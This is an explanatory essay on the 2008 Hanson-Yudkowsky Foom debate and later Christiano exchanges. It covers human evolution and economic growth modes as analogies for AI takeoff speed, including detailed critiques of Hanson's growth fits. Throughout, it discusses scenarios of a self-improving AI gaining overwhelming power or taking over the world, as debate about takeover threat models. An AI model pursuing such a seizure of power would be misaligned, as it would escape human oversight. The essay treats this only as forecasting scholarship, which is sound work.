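# Human evolution and economic history as analogies for AI takeoff: the 2008 Foom debate, the 2018 essays and the 2021 dialogues

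## What was the dispute, and what are the two analogies?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Nobody has yet observed a complete takeoff, so forecasters have looked for precedents, and two have dominated the argument. One is the evolution of humans from apes. The other is the history of economic growth, which changed pace when farming began and again when industry began. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set these precedents against each other on a shared blog in 2008. Yudkowsky had much the same dispute with the AI researcher Paul Christiano in 2021.

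Yudkowsky defended what both men came to call "foom", or hard takeoff, in which one AI system improves itself to overwhelming power in days or months. Hanson also expected a huge acceleration, but of the whole economy, with the gains spread over many owners and machines. Later writers called a takeoff fast if weaker AI has little large-scale economic effect beforehand, and slow (or continuous) if slightly weaker AI has already transformed the economy by the time the strongest systems arrive. A slow takeoff can still be quick in calendar time, because "slow" describes the order of events.

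### Who argued, and when

Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University. He also trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI published the 2008 posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In it, Hanson says the two agreed that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should already be working out how to make it friendly.

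Christiano joined the dispute later. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), an overview of the dispute, the blogger Scott Alexander describes him as the heir to Hanson's gradualist side. Christiano was only relatively gradualist, since he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

The main exchanges were these:

- September 1998: Hanson and Yudkowsky argue on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who expected technology to transform the human condition.
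- June 2008: Hanson publishes his argument from economic history, and Yudkowsky posts first replies.
- November to December 2008: the main debate runs on the blog Overcoming Bias, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller.
- June 2011: the two debate in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, as LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records.
- 2013: MIRI publishes the book, which includes a new technical report by Yudkowsky, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.
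- 2018: Christiano publishes the essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which revisits some of Hanson's arguments and adds others.
- Late 2021 to early 2022: Yudkowsky and Christiano argue across blog posts and chat logs, and Alexander and others comment.

### The intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea under dispute in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. His argument leaves open how fast this would happen and whether the designing would go on inside one machine or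 across an entire industry.

Yudkowsky's version is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and each gain makes the next easier to find. In the 2008 debate he illustrated this roughly with a wheelbarrow. When a labourer pushes it at constant speed (dx/dt = c), the graph of distance against time is a straight line. The graph becomes an exponential curve if the speed is instead proportional to the distance already covered (dx/dt = kx).

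Feedback of this kind can also die out. Suppose each unit of improvement makes possible a further r units. If r is one half, the gains run 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and the total never passes 2. If r is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Yudkowsky (1998) described such a threshold on the Extropians list, writing that each increment of intelligence either yields enough extra efficiency to sustain the reaction or fails to. He inferred that a self-improving AI would advance in sharp leaps with bottlenecks between them. Even if r is above 1, the pace also depends on how long each round of improvement takes, which might be an hour or a decade. Neither r nor the length of a round was known in 1998 or 2008, which is largely why the debaters turned to history.

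### The two analogies

The hominid analogy starts from the split between the human and chimpanzee lines, some seven million years ago. For hundreds of millions of years before that, evolution had produced slightly brainier animals, with better memories or a few more instincts. Then one lineage acquired language, abstract thought and technology, and in a very short time by evolutionary standards it had nuclear weapons and spaceships. Yudkowsky, who drew on a wider theory of how minds and natural selection search for good designs, took this as evidence that a small change in the design of a mind can have very large effects. The analogy suggests that AI capabilities may jump suddenly after a long run of progress that gave little hint of it. It also suggests that power may become concentrated, because whoever makes the jump first may take everything, as humans did without sharing their advantage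 with other apes.

The growth-mode analogy divides economic history into growth modes, eras in which the economy has a roughly constant doubling time. Hanson counts hunting, farming and industry as modes, each much faster than the one before. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he argued that machine intelligence could start another, and that the world economy, which now doubles in about fifteen years, could soon double in a week to a month. This conclusion about speed is dramatic too, but the transition would take up to a few years and the whole economy would go through it together. Hanson's conclusion about concentration is close to the opposite of Yudkowsky's. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe. In *Outside View of Singularity* (a blog post, June 2008), Hanson expected only moderate inequality from the next transition,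 "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

The two precedents overlap, because Hanson's list of transitions also includes the arrival of humans about two million years ago. He granted that first movers had gained more in the older transitions than in the recent ones, so he saw the rise of humans as an early point on a trend towards gains being shared more widely. Yudkowsky thought it a far better guide than farming or industry because the brain itself had changed.

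### Three questions that ran together

In November 2008 Hanson suggested that he and Yudkowsky disagreed most about how likely a single hand-coded AI was to go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance under 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it over 10%. "Hand-coded" distinguishes this kind of AI from an emulation, a computer copy of a scanned human brain, which Hanson thought was more likely to come first.

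That proposition combines three claims: that growth becomes very fast, that it jumps without warning, and that one project gets far ahead of the rest. A person could accept any of them without the others. Hanson accepted growth far faster than any on record, and he wrote that earlier growth modes had appeared "with little warning". He rejected the idea of a lone winner, and of a rise to power in days or weeks. A sudden jump need not favour a single project if its rivals can copy the key insight at once, and a project could also become dominant without a jump by compounding a modest lead over many years.

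Alexander's overview shows how easily the questions merge. He writes that if takeoff is slow, people will have time to test weaker systems and persuade governments. If it is fast, the safety work must be ready beforehand, and a single actor will have complete control of the process. The need for preparation does follow from a lack of warning, but the claim about control also assumes that the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by more time than the takeoff lasts.

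The debaters sometimes kept these matters separate. In June 2008, Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had offered a theory of growth rates but had so far said nothing about inequality between those who make a transition first and everyone else. That November, Yudkowsky told Hanson that a post on what lets one competitor outrun the others should have been titled "Local vs. Global Takeoff". Yudkowsky's 2013 report has a separate section on local and distributed intelligence explosions.

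### Outside view, inside view and reference class

The choice of precedent reflected a disagreement about how to forecast in general. A forecaster taking the inside view works from a model of this case's causes, including the plan, the obstacles and the likely course of events. The outside view is a forecast based on how a set of similar past cases, called the reference class, turned out.

Someone who lists the presents, plans the trips and expects to finish Christmas shopping by 15 December is taking the inside view. The outside view is to expect to finish on the 24th because that is what happened in each of the last five years. The outside view will probably be more accurate, because plans tend to leave out the traffic and the crowds. Hanson took the distinction from Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who drew it in 1993. He complained that nearly everything written about a coming "singularity"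 (his word for an overwhelming break with past trends) took the inside view. He thought people who reason through imagined details forget how quickly their errors add up.

Yudkowsky's reply of the same month, *The Outside View's Domain*, accepts the shopping case because one Christmas is much like another, but disputes how far it extends. Someone who always finishes the shopping one day early should not conclude that they will also finish a textbook one day before its deadline. The reply takes the form of a dialogue in which Plato argues that life must come from death, as waking comes from sleep. His opponent asks why life is not more like a candle, which burns out and does not light again the next day. Two people who choose different reference classes can each accuse the other of ignoring the outside view, and neither can settle the matter.

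This does not answer Hanson's worry that anyone who dislikes a forecast can claim the present case is special. He recalled the people who had thought the old rules did not apply to dotcom companies. Yudkowsky had his character Plato make the same complaint about managers who insist that their software project is unlike all the others.

Both objections have force when the subject is AI, because the reference classes are tiny. Hanson's has perhaps four members, counting the first animal brains, and the class of species that reached human intelligence has one. In an earlier mailing-list post, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky reserved the term "outside view" for cases where one can look up what happened the last dozen times someone tried much the same thing, a standard that neither analogy meets.

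### The question Hanson asked in 1998

By then, Hanson had been pressing Yudkowsky about his evidence for ten years. On 7 September 1998, Yudkowsky posted *Human AI to superhuman* to the Extropians list, replying to the philosopher Max More, who doubted that human-level AI would immediately become drastically superintelligent. Yudkowsky argued that a "seed AI", a program able to improve its own code, could make the jump, and that human experience was no guide to it. Hanson replied the next day, asking "where *do* you draw your conclusions from" if not from other cases of growing intelligence.

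He then drew three lessons from human history. People make the easy, valuable improvements first, so the harder problems that remain offset the gains from being smarter. Growth is social, in that a whole economy improves together. Big, easy wins are rare, and most progress comes from accumulating many small ones. He asked why an isolated AI should find a long stream of big wins in its own design.

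Yudkowsky answered within hours that this was "not a time for analogic reasoning". He argued that evolution had optimized humans from outside, whereas a seed AI would optimize itself, which nothing in nature had done. Yet in the same message he cited the "very sharp" rise of the Cro-Magnons, early modern humans in Europe, and forecast a "self-enhancing rise of the Cro-Magnons" for AI. He also described the history of AI research as a few great successes in a wasteland of failures.

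Two days later, Hanson pointed out that these were analogies and disputed what they showed. If AI progress came from half a dozen big insights, he argued, someone could write them on a single page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He also said that the Cro-Magnon population had not grown a hundredfold in a few years. He argued that growth rates had changed sharply in the past, but levels had not.

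On 17 September Hanson listed about ten possible analogies, including the evolution of the biosphere, the growth of cities, scientific progress and the world economy, and asked which of them Yudkowsky would accept as relevant. "None, of course," Yudkowsky replied. He considered analogies worthless, including those in his favour. But he brought up the Cro-Magnons again, asking whether anyone could have predicted them by extrapolating from Neanderthals. This use of the case is easier to defend than the earlier one, because a single past leap can refute a rule that the future always resembles the past. It cannot show that the next change will be a leap.

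The discussion then turned to measurement. Yudkowsky had written that he neither knew nor cared about rapid world economic growth, and that he expected minds with a billion times a human's raw power. Hanson answered on 18 September that "times human power" had no clear meaning, since machines already beat people by such margins at arithmetic. He proposed measuring intelligence by the income it can command and dating the transition by growth rates, and said Yudkowsky would have to supply other measures if he rejected these. Hanson had already used historical trends in a June 1998 paper, listed among *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, to forecast a shift to a much faster mode of growth in roughly a century and a half.

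## How does the growth-mode argument work, and how good are its numbers?

Hanson bases his forecast on curves fitted to estimates of the world economy over the past two million years, and his predicted doubling time has changed over the years. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a short message from June 1998, he wrote that the economy might shift within about fifty years to a doubling time "between one month and four years". The May 2000 revision of his fuller paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. By 2008 his estimate was a week to a month. Most of these differences come from his choice of formula.

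### The data

Economists can estimate world output directly for only the last century or two. For earlier periods they have population figures, which get cruder the further back they go. In 1998 Brad DeLong, an economic historian at Berkeley, combined the two. Before industry most people lived near subsistence, so output rose roughly in line with population, and DeLong used a simple relation between population growth and income per person to estimate the rest. Hanson used this series but dropped its population figures for before 10,000 BC, which were forty-year-old speculations from a single source. He replaced them with two more recent estimates, of about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. The resulting series has 54 data points.

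The hunting era's doubling time is easy to check from the population figures Hanson gave in IEEE Spectrum. Growth from 10,000 protohumans to 4 million people is a 400-fold rise, or about 8.6 doublings. Over two million years, that is one doubling roughly every 230,000 years. His intermediate figure of half a million is consistent with this rate, since it implies a doubling every 221,000 years before that point and every 247,000 years after it.

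But three data points cannot show that growth was steady between them. The genetic study Hanson relied on concluded only that exponential growth could not be rejected, which is much weaker than finding that growth was exponential.

### Two ways to combine the modes

Hanson first modeled world product as a sum of exponential terms, one for each growth mode, each with its own fixed doubling time. A faster-growing term starts out too small to notice, then overtakes the slower one and determines the overall growth rate. Four terms fit the record with an average error of 1.8%, and three fit visibly worse. Hanson could interpret only three of the four. He thought the other, with a doubling time of 58 years, appeared because the change from farming to industry had been slower than a plain sum allows.

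He then tried a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES). It combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The power a sets how readily one mode replaces the other. With a = 1, the formula is a plain sum. When a is very large, C is the larger of the two, and the economy switches modes instantly. As a falls towards zero, the switch takes longer. Hanson reads a value above 1 as a sign that the modes are substitutes, and a value below 1 as a sign that they are complements.

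The economy's growth rate is an average of the two modes' rates, in which the new mode has weight y^a/(x^a + y^a), where x is the old mode's term and y is the new mode's. Hanson's fit gives a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming, so farming had 99.6% of the weight once its term was ten times the hunting term. For industry the fit gives a = 0.094, and an industrial term ten times the farming term has only 55% of the weight. On these figures, farming's weight rose from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, roughly a hundredth of a hunting-era doubling time. The same rise takes about 430 years for industry, nearly half of a farming-era doubling time.

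Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so farming grew at hunting's expense, whereas farming and industry helped each other. Better farming freed workers for industry, and farms could often use industrial technology.

With the CES formula three modes were enough, and the average error fell slightly, to 1.7%. The two fits give different accounts of the recent past:

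| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Became dominant, plain sum | Doubling time, CES | Became dominant, CES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In the CES version, industry's own doubling time is 6.3 years, but the world economy was doubling only about every fifteen years because it was still in the middle of a long transition.

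### From the fit to a forecast

To forecast the next transition, Hanson assumed that it would resemble the earlier ones in how much faster the economy grows in the new mode and how many times the economy doubles before that mode arrives. He counted doublings because a new mode might be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology.

Hanson estimated how fast the next growth mode would be from the speedups between earlier ones. As a reference point before hunting, he used the size of the largest animal brains, which doubled about every 34 million years. In the CES fit, hunting grew about 150 times faster than brains had, farming about 250 times faster than hunting, and industry about 145 times faster than farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by those factors gives his range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode's doubling time. He called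 this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The forecast's precision depends on the formula. The plain sum has as many free parameters as the CES version and fits almost as well, but it splits the step from farming to industry into two smaller steps. Its sample values for the next doubling time are 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. The historical record therefore gives little reason to prefer a forecast of two weeks to one of four years. Hanson said he preferred the CES version.

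His dates for the next transition are even less precise. Hunting lasted through about nine doublings of world product and farming through about seven and a half. Industry had already passed nine by 2000, so a simple comparison puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996. Counting only the doublings of the dominant term changes the dates to 2067 and 2075. Using the brain era's sixteen doublings gives 2072 or 2120, depending on the method.

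Hanson also tested both formulas by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with the twentieth century. World product rose 37-fold, and the plain sum forecast a 35-fold rise. The CES version forecast only a 22-fold rise, mainly because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition at 2060. Its estimate of industry's doubling time barely differed, at 6.4 years. Hanson concluded that growth rates were more reliable than dates.

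Later data allow another test of Hanson's models. David Roodman, an economist then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, reports in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) that world product doubled between 2000 and 2019. Hanson's CES parameters, run forward over the same years, give a rise of about 2.7-fold, and his plain sum gives about 2.4-fold. Nineteen years that include a financial crisis are too few to refute either model, and Hanson and Roodman use different data series. Still, under the CES version the doubling time should have fallen towards six years, but it rose.

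### Where "a week to a month" comes from

The arithmetic in the IEEE Spectrum article does not work as printed. Hanson gave the current doubling time as fifteen years and the past speed-ups as 250-fold (hunting to farming) and 60-fold (farming to industry). Fifteen years is about 5,480 days, and dividing by those speed-ups gives 22 and 91 days. The next doubling time should therefore be between three weeks and three months, but the article gives a week to a month.

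The most likely explanation is the 6.3-year figure from the CES fit. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004), an earlier essay for general readers, Hanson said the economy was slowly approaching "a real industry doubling time of about six years" and forecast a next doubling time of seven to sixteen days. Dividing 6.3 years by 60 and by 250 gives 38 days and 9 days, close to a month and a week. Hanson never mentions the six-year figure or shows the calculation in the 2008 article, so this is a reconstruction.

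If it is right, the published range mixes two models. The 60-fold speed-up from farming to industry is based on an industrial economy that doubles every fifteen years. If the doubling time is about 6.3 years, the speed-up was closer to 145-fold. Using fifteen years throughout gives a doubling time for the next growth mode of three weeks to three months, and using 6.3 years throughout gives nine to sixteen days.

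Evidence in the article is also hard to reconcile with the shorter figure. Hanson reported that world growth was relatively steady from 1950 to 2003, with little sign of recent acceleration, but under the CES fit the doubling time should have fallen from about 19 years to about 14 over that period.

The same gap appears in *Reality and Fantasy in Economic Revolutions*, a 2006 essay in the online magazine Cato Unbound. Hanson wrote that each mode had grown over a hundred times faster than the last, that the economy now doubled every fifteen years, and that the next mode should double every week or two. Going from fifteen years to a week or two requires a 400- to 800-fold speed-up. In a later blog post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he gave a doubling time of a month or less, which is nearer to what the fifteen-year figure supports.

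The forecast is dramatic despite this discrepancy, since an economy that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year. But the discrepancy undercuts the claim to precision, and the figure of "a week to a month" probably relies on an acceleration that has not appeared.

Hanson's description of the transition allows slightly more warning than the doubling times suggest. In the 2004 essay he imagined a change as gradual as the industrial revolution, starting from 6% growth in 2040. Growth in 2041 would look like an ordinary fluctuation, then rise to 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. He said a repeat of the farming transition would be more abrupt. Christiano later based his definition of slow takeoff on a similar question about the order in which output doublings occur.

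### What would drive the next mode

A pattern in growth rates doesn't explain its own causes, and Hanson granted that economists still know little about what caused the earlier transitions. His argument for machine intelligence starts from where the economy's money goes. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so a cheap substitute for human labour would affect almost everything. Farming, mining, energy and transport each account for only a small share, so even a spectacular improvement in one of them would add little to overall growth.

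Machines have mostly raised the value of human work so far, because they do some tasks and leave people to do the rest. Growth therefore still depends on a workforce that takes decades to rear and educate. Hanson pointed out that factories can already double their physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, but the extra capital is of little use without extra workers. If factories could make the workers too, the economy would follow what economists call an AK model. Output is Y = AK, where K is capital (now including machine workers) and A is how much each unit of capital produces. If owners reinvest a fixed share s of output, and wear and tear is small, capital grows at the rate sA. In the model, this rate doesn't fall as K grows, because labour is no longer scarce.

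This mechanism is a separate reason to expect dramatic change, and it requires machines only to match people. But it is less exact than the historical pattern seems to be. In the 2000 version of his growth paper, Hanson wrote that his formal model of machine intelligence gave doubling times of "a year or so, or even much less".

Hanson also argued against the intelligence explosion on the grounds that past transitions were rare. He reasoned that thousands of factors affect growth, so there are millions of possible feedback loops, and perhaps five of them have ever produced a large jump in the growth rate. Being able to imagine smarter machines designing smarter machines is therefore weak evidence that this loop will produce the next jump. This is a fair point about the burden of proof, but it applies to any proposed loop, including factories that make their own workers. Hanson answers that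 standard growth theory already shows how the factory loop would work.

Hal Finney, a programmer who circulated the 2004 essay on the Extropians' mailing list, asked how it could be reconciled with Hanson's other work. Hanson had argued there that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a very widely useful technology such as the computer, and that a single new technology was unlikely to push the economy quickly into very high growth. The share of income that goes to labour explains why machine workers could matter more than computers did, but not why firms would adopt them within five years.

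Economists still raise this objection, including some who expect a great deal from AI. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI capabilities are exploding but expect them to affect output with long and variable lags. They consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. Their claim covers only that period, so it bears more on how abrupt Hanson's transition would be than on whether it will happen this century.

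### Who gains from a transition

Hanson also saw the advantage of early adopters shrink across the series, and in *Outside View of Singularity* he suggested three contributing causes.

One factor is the number of generations in a doubling time. If the first group to find a new way of life keeps its advantage for a fixed fraction of a doubling, then more generations per doubling give its descendants more time to outbreed everyone else's. At 25 years to a generation, a hunting-era doubling contained more than 9,000 generations, a farming-era doubling contained 36, and an industrial-era doubling contains less than one.

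Another of Hanson's causes is information sharing. When lineages cannot share what they know, an advantage spreads mainly by its holders displacing other lineages. But neighbours can copy a crop or a steam engine, and displacement falls as copying gets easier. His remaining cause is interdependence. Groups that rely on one another tend to rise together, which he used to explain Britain's small lead over its neighbours, and such groups have been getting larger.

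Hanson acknowledged that the first cause is sensitive to changes in generation time. It could easily reverse with software. If a machine worker takes an hour to copy, an economy that doubles in a week goes through 168 generations per doubling, more than a farming-era economy did. He considered the other two trends relatively robust, but a commenter on the post objected that people could usually reverse-engineer farming and industrial techniques, whereas a developer can keep an AI's code on its own server. We can't learn from history how well AI developers will keep their secrets. Hanson also offered no measure of inequality for any of the transitions, so the downward trend is his judgement about a handful of cases.

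Hanson's own later wording was less reassuring. In *Flexible Law Wins*, a blog post on which places would do best, he repeated that inequality from transitions seems to have fallen, but he thought the next one would probably produce large inequalities too. He expected the winners to be prosperous, well-balanced economies whose laws can change quickly. The IEEE Spectrum article describes a different kind of winner-take-all effect. Investors would copy only the most productive emulated minds, so the machine population might consist mainly of trillions of copies of each of a few people. "Moderate inequality" is therefore an incomplete account of what Hanson expected, though none of these outcomes amounts to one project taking over the world.

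### Steps or a smooth curve

Another reading of the record has no separate modes at all. Perhaps the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, because more people have more ideas and everybody can use an idea once somebody has had it. In symbols,

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

where y is the size of the economy. If B is zero, this is ordinary exponential growth. If B is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the shrinking intervals add up to a finite total, so the formula reaches infinity on a particular date. This is hyperbolic growth. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population in 1960 and got Friday 13 November 2026. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built an economic model along these lines, in which a larger population speeds up technological progress, and tested it statistically.

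Roodman extended the approach to world product and allowed for random shocks, such as an epidemic that delays an invention by centuries. Using data from 10,000 BC onwards, he estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling takes roughly two-thirds as long. The model's median date for infinite output is 2047. The agricultural and industrial revolutions, which are central to Hanson's account, appear on Roodman's graph as only "gentle undulations" around a straight line.

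Roodman does not expect output to become infinite, which would violate the laws of physics. He suggests that the projection may indicate the direction of output, with AI the most plausible cause of a great increase, or that it may be a sign that the system is unstable and could also collapse.

Hanson had considered the hyperbola and rejected it. The best one he could fit reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, against less than 2% for either of his own models. The comparison somewhat favours his models, since each has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has three. Roodman raised the general problem of judging fit in comments on Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a 2020 critique of the hyperbolic reading. He argued that every curve fits if a modeller adds an error term without saying how the errors arise. He noted that neither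 Garfinkel's paper nor Hanson's had dealt systematically with how to measure fit, and that Kremer's was the only earlier paper he had found that did.

Recent growth fits Hanson's sequence of modes better than it fits a hyperbola. On a hyperbola growth keeps accelerating, yet output per person in the United States has grown at a steady average of 1.7% a year since 1820. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* extrapolates from several periods, and its extrapolation from 1300 to 1950 puts the explosion in the late twentieth century. A sequence of modes allows for long stretches of steady growth but, unlike Kremer's model, doesn't explain why the growth rate changes when it does.

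The choice between these readings affects the form of AI-driven change more than its size, since both allow for explosive growth this century. On the hyperbolic reading, AI would restore an old trend through the familiar feedback between ideas and output, without a rare break between eras. Another possibility, which Roodman treats as the reasonable inside view, is that population growth keeps slowing, poorer countries finish catching up, and world growth settles at 2.5% a year or less.

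### How much the deep past can support

Three modes of world product give two transitions. Hanson got a third by including brain size, though he noted that growth in brain size is not obviously growth in world product. Going further back makes the series longer but less regular. In 2004 he put the expansion of the universe before brains and found a speed-up of about 300-fold between the two. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* he used genomes instead, which he said had doubled about every half billion years. Brain size, which doubled every thirty million years, grew only about 17 times faster than genomes. A 17-fold speed-up today would give a doubling time of nearly eleven months.

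The fitted equations also have odd implications if taken literally. In the plain sum, every mode has been growing at its own rate since the beginning. An industrial sector that doubles every fifteen years and became dominant in 1903 would have been about 10^132 times smaller in 4700 BC, far less than one person's output. Hanson's suggestion that a mode cannot start until the economy is large enough makes more sense, but his equations do not include such a threshold.

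In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson agreed that the evidence on animals, foragers and early farmers is "pretty poor", and he proposed a test that does not depend on population counts. If hunting was a single growth mode, growth should have accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming reached nearly full speed about 5,000 years ago, with no separate revolution as large as the one in human behaviour that many archaeologists had dated to about 50,000 years ago. In support, he cited new finds that stone-tipped spears in South Africa were 200,000 years older than researchers had thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan contained artifacts typical of much later sites.

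The finds count against a sudden revolution in behaviour, but they give less support to the model behind the two-week forecast. In the CES fit, farming takes over in a few thousand years, and an acceleration spread over 95,000 years is far more gradual than that. Hyperbolic growth would also produce smooth change.

Roodman, who had put more statistical work into such data than almost anyone, doubted that elaborate mathematics gave more insight than informal argument when the figures were this bad. Hanson also became more cautious about his own result. In May 2000 he wrote that it was "hard to escape the conclusion" that the economy would probably see a very dramatic change within a century, if one took the model seriously and expected the next transition to resemble the old ones. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode might appear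 in that time. He never claimed that the pattern had to continue, and in the 2008 debate he gave odds that it would break. He defended his approach in IEEE Spectrum by arguing that past transitions are among the few concrete guides anyone has, and that it would be foolish to ignore them.

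## How did each side attack the other's analogy in 2008, and what did it grant?

Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's growth modes mainly because he doubted that anyone could extend a trend past a change in whatever had been producing it. Better population figures would not have answered this objection. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was relying on concepts of his own that nobody else had tested. They argued over both objections in blog posts and comments between June and November 2008, and each conceded some points.

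### Extending a trend past a change in its causes

At a conference in Oxford shortly before the main debate, Hanson had suggested checking Yudkowsky's theory against past growth rates. Yudkowsky later wrote that this had never occurred to him. In *The Weak Inside View* (18 November), he explained why he thought he could do without such a check.

An engineer who understands every part of a rocket can calculate its path to the Moon before anyone launches it. The outside view works better for a project that closely resembles many earlier ones. Yudkowsky thought both methods break down when something new changes the underlying causes. He argued that a forecaster can then only picture the causes at work and draw loose conclusions where the support strongly favors one side, a method he called the weak inside view.

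Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He accepted extending the trend from 2008 to 2015, but objected to the futurist Ray Kurzweil extending it well beyond the arrival of superintelligent machines. Yudkowsky argued that human engineers produced the trend, and that their brains ran at the same speed throughout the period the data cover. If machines that think a million times faster take over the engineering, progress should speed up. He would not say by how much, or whether the curve would still be exponential.

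The same objection applies to Hanson's forecast, because he inferred the speed of the next growth mode from the ratios between earlier ones. Yudkowsky asked why those transitions had happened, why they had resembled each other and whether the same causes were still operating. He pointed out that house prices had also risen for a long time and then fallen, even without a great change in what drives them.

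Yudkowsky wrote that it was hard to think of a past case in which a loose causal argument had competed with a trend of this kind, let alone beaten it, though he added that he might just not know enough history. So his method had no track record, which was close to Hanson's objection to it.

Hanson replied the next day in *Abstraction, Not Analogy*. He rejected the choice between deep causes and surface resemblances. He argued that every comparison keeps some features and ignores the rest, and that whether it is a good one depends on the question. For example, a hammer and a mask may have a similar texture and colour, which doesn't affect how easy they are to carry in a toolkit but matters a great deal to someone hanging them on a wall. Hanson claimed that the useful concepts for understanding the creation of machine minds came from academic studies of innovation and economic growth, and that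 the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were relevantly similar in those terms.

Yudkowsky's answer, *Whence Your Abstractions?* (20 November), concerned how people form such groups. Someone who has seen hemlock kill other people can predict that it will kill Socrates, but someone who knows how the poison disrupts the junction between nerve and muscle can predict the death without having seen one. Yudkowsky noted that all of Hanson's hammer examples assess the hammer directly, rather than drawing a new conclusion about it from its membership of a group. But Hanson was drawing conclusions about AI by grouping it with farming and industry. Yudkowsky wrote that to apply the word "singularity" to human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI alike "is very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

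Hanson denied that the list was arbitrary. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a stronger feedback loop suddenly speeds up a system whose capacity depends mainly on its knowledge. Growth economists had studied such systems for decades, and thousands of researchers had tried out their concepts.

This defends some of Hanson's concepts better than others. Economists have much experience with ideas such as diminishing returns and the spread of knowledge between firms, but they had not established that humans, farming and industry form a single series. That was Hanson's own reading of very sparse data. Economists' experience also comes from economies run by human minds, so it is weak evidence about what happens when the minds change. But Yudkowsky had shown only that Hanson's grouping needed a defence, and he had no better grouping to offer. The only event he would compare with self-improving AI was the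 origin of life, and he used that comparison just to suggest how large the change might be.

In an earlier exchange, in June, Yudkowsky could believe that a series of drugs, each adding five IQ points, would cut the economy's doubling time to something like seven years, but he thought a fully self-improving AI would go far beyond monthly doublings. He found it absurd to predict a one-month doubling time for whichever of the two came next. Hanson replied that his estimate was unconditional, averaging over all the innovations that might come next, and that he had never claimed they would all have the same effect. He added that neither man had said full machine intelligence would be the next big innovation, so their claims did not obviously conflict.

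That reply is fair, but it relies on an average over every possible innovation. Such an average cannot show what would follow from a self-improving AI in particular, which is what the two sides spent November arguing about.

### The test against fossils, farming and industry

Hanson's most direct attack was to work out what the past should look like if Yudkowsky were right. Yudkowsky treated both evolution and human thought as searches through a huge space of possible designs. Most innovations, such as wings or steam engines, are things the search finds, but a few change how the search works, as sex did by letting natural selection combine genes from two parents. Yudkowsky used the term "protected meta level" for the part of the process that does the searching, which its own discoveries hardly ever alter. He wrote that when a change reaches this level, history enters a new epoch and "everything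 proceeds faster from there".

In *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism* (23 June), Hanson turned this into a ranking of what should speed up growth the most. Entirely new kinds of search, such as natural selection or human brains with culture, should produce the biggest jumps, followed by improvements to an existing search, such as cells, sex, writing and science. Everything else should matter less.

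He first compared the ranking with the main events in the fossil record:

- any cells, 3.8 billion years ago
- bacteria-like cells in filaments, 3.5 billion
- single cells with a nucleus, 1.8 billion
- organisms with a nucleus that reproduce sexually, 1.1 billion
- animals, 0.6 billion

Hanson thought that perhaps two of the five were improvements to the search and that none was a new kind of search. He added that the beginning of human culture is far less noticeable than any of them. He accepted that the fossil record is too poor to expect a close match.

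Hanson had more confidence in the economic record. He estimated that the arrivals of humans, farming and industry each multiplied the growth rate by between 145 and 250. If human culture was a new kind of search and the other two were not, the first jump should have been much larger than the others. He also doubted the causes Yudkowsky seemed to propose. Writing could hardly have caused farming, because few people could write and what they wrote did not help farming much. Hanson granted that writing and farming arrived at roughly the same time, but the earliest known writing is several thousand years younger than the earliest farms, which strengthens his case.

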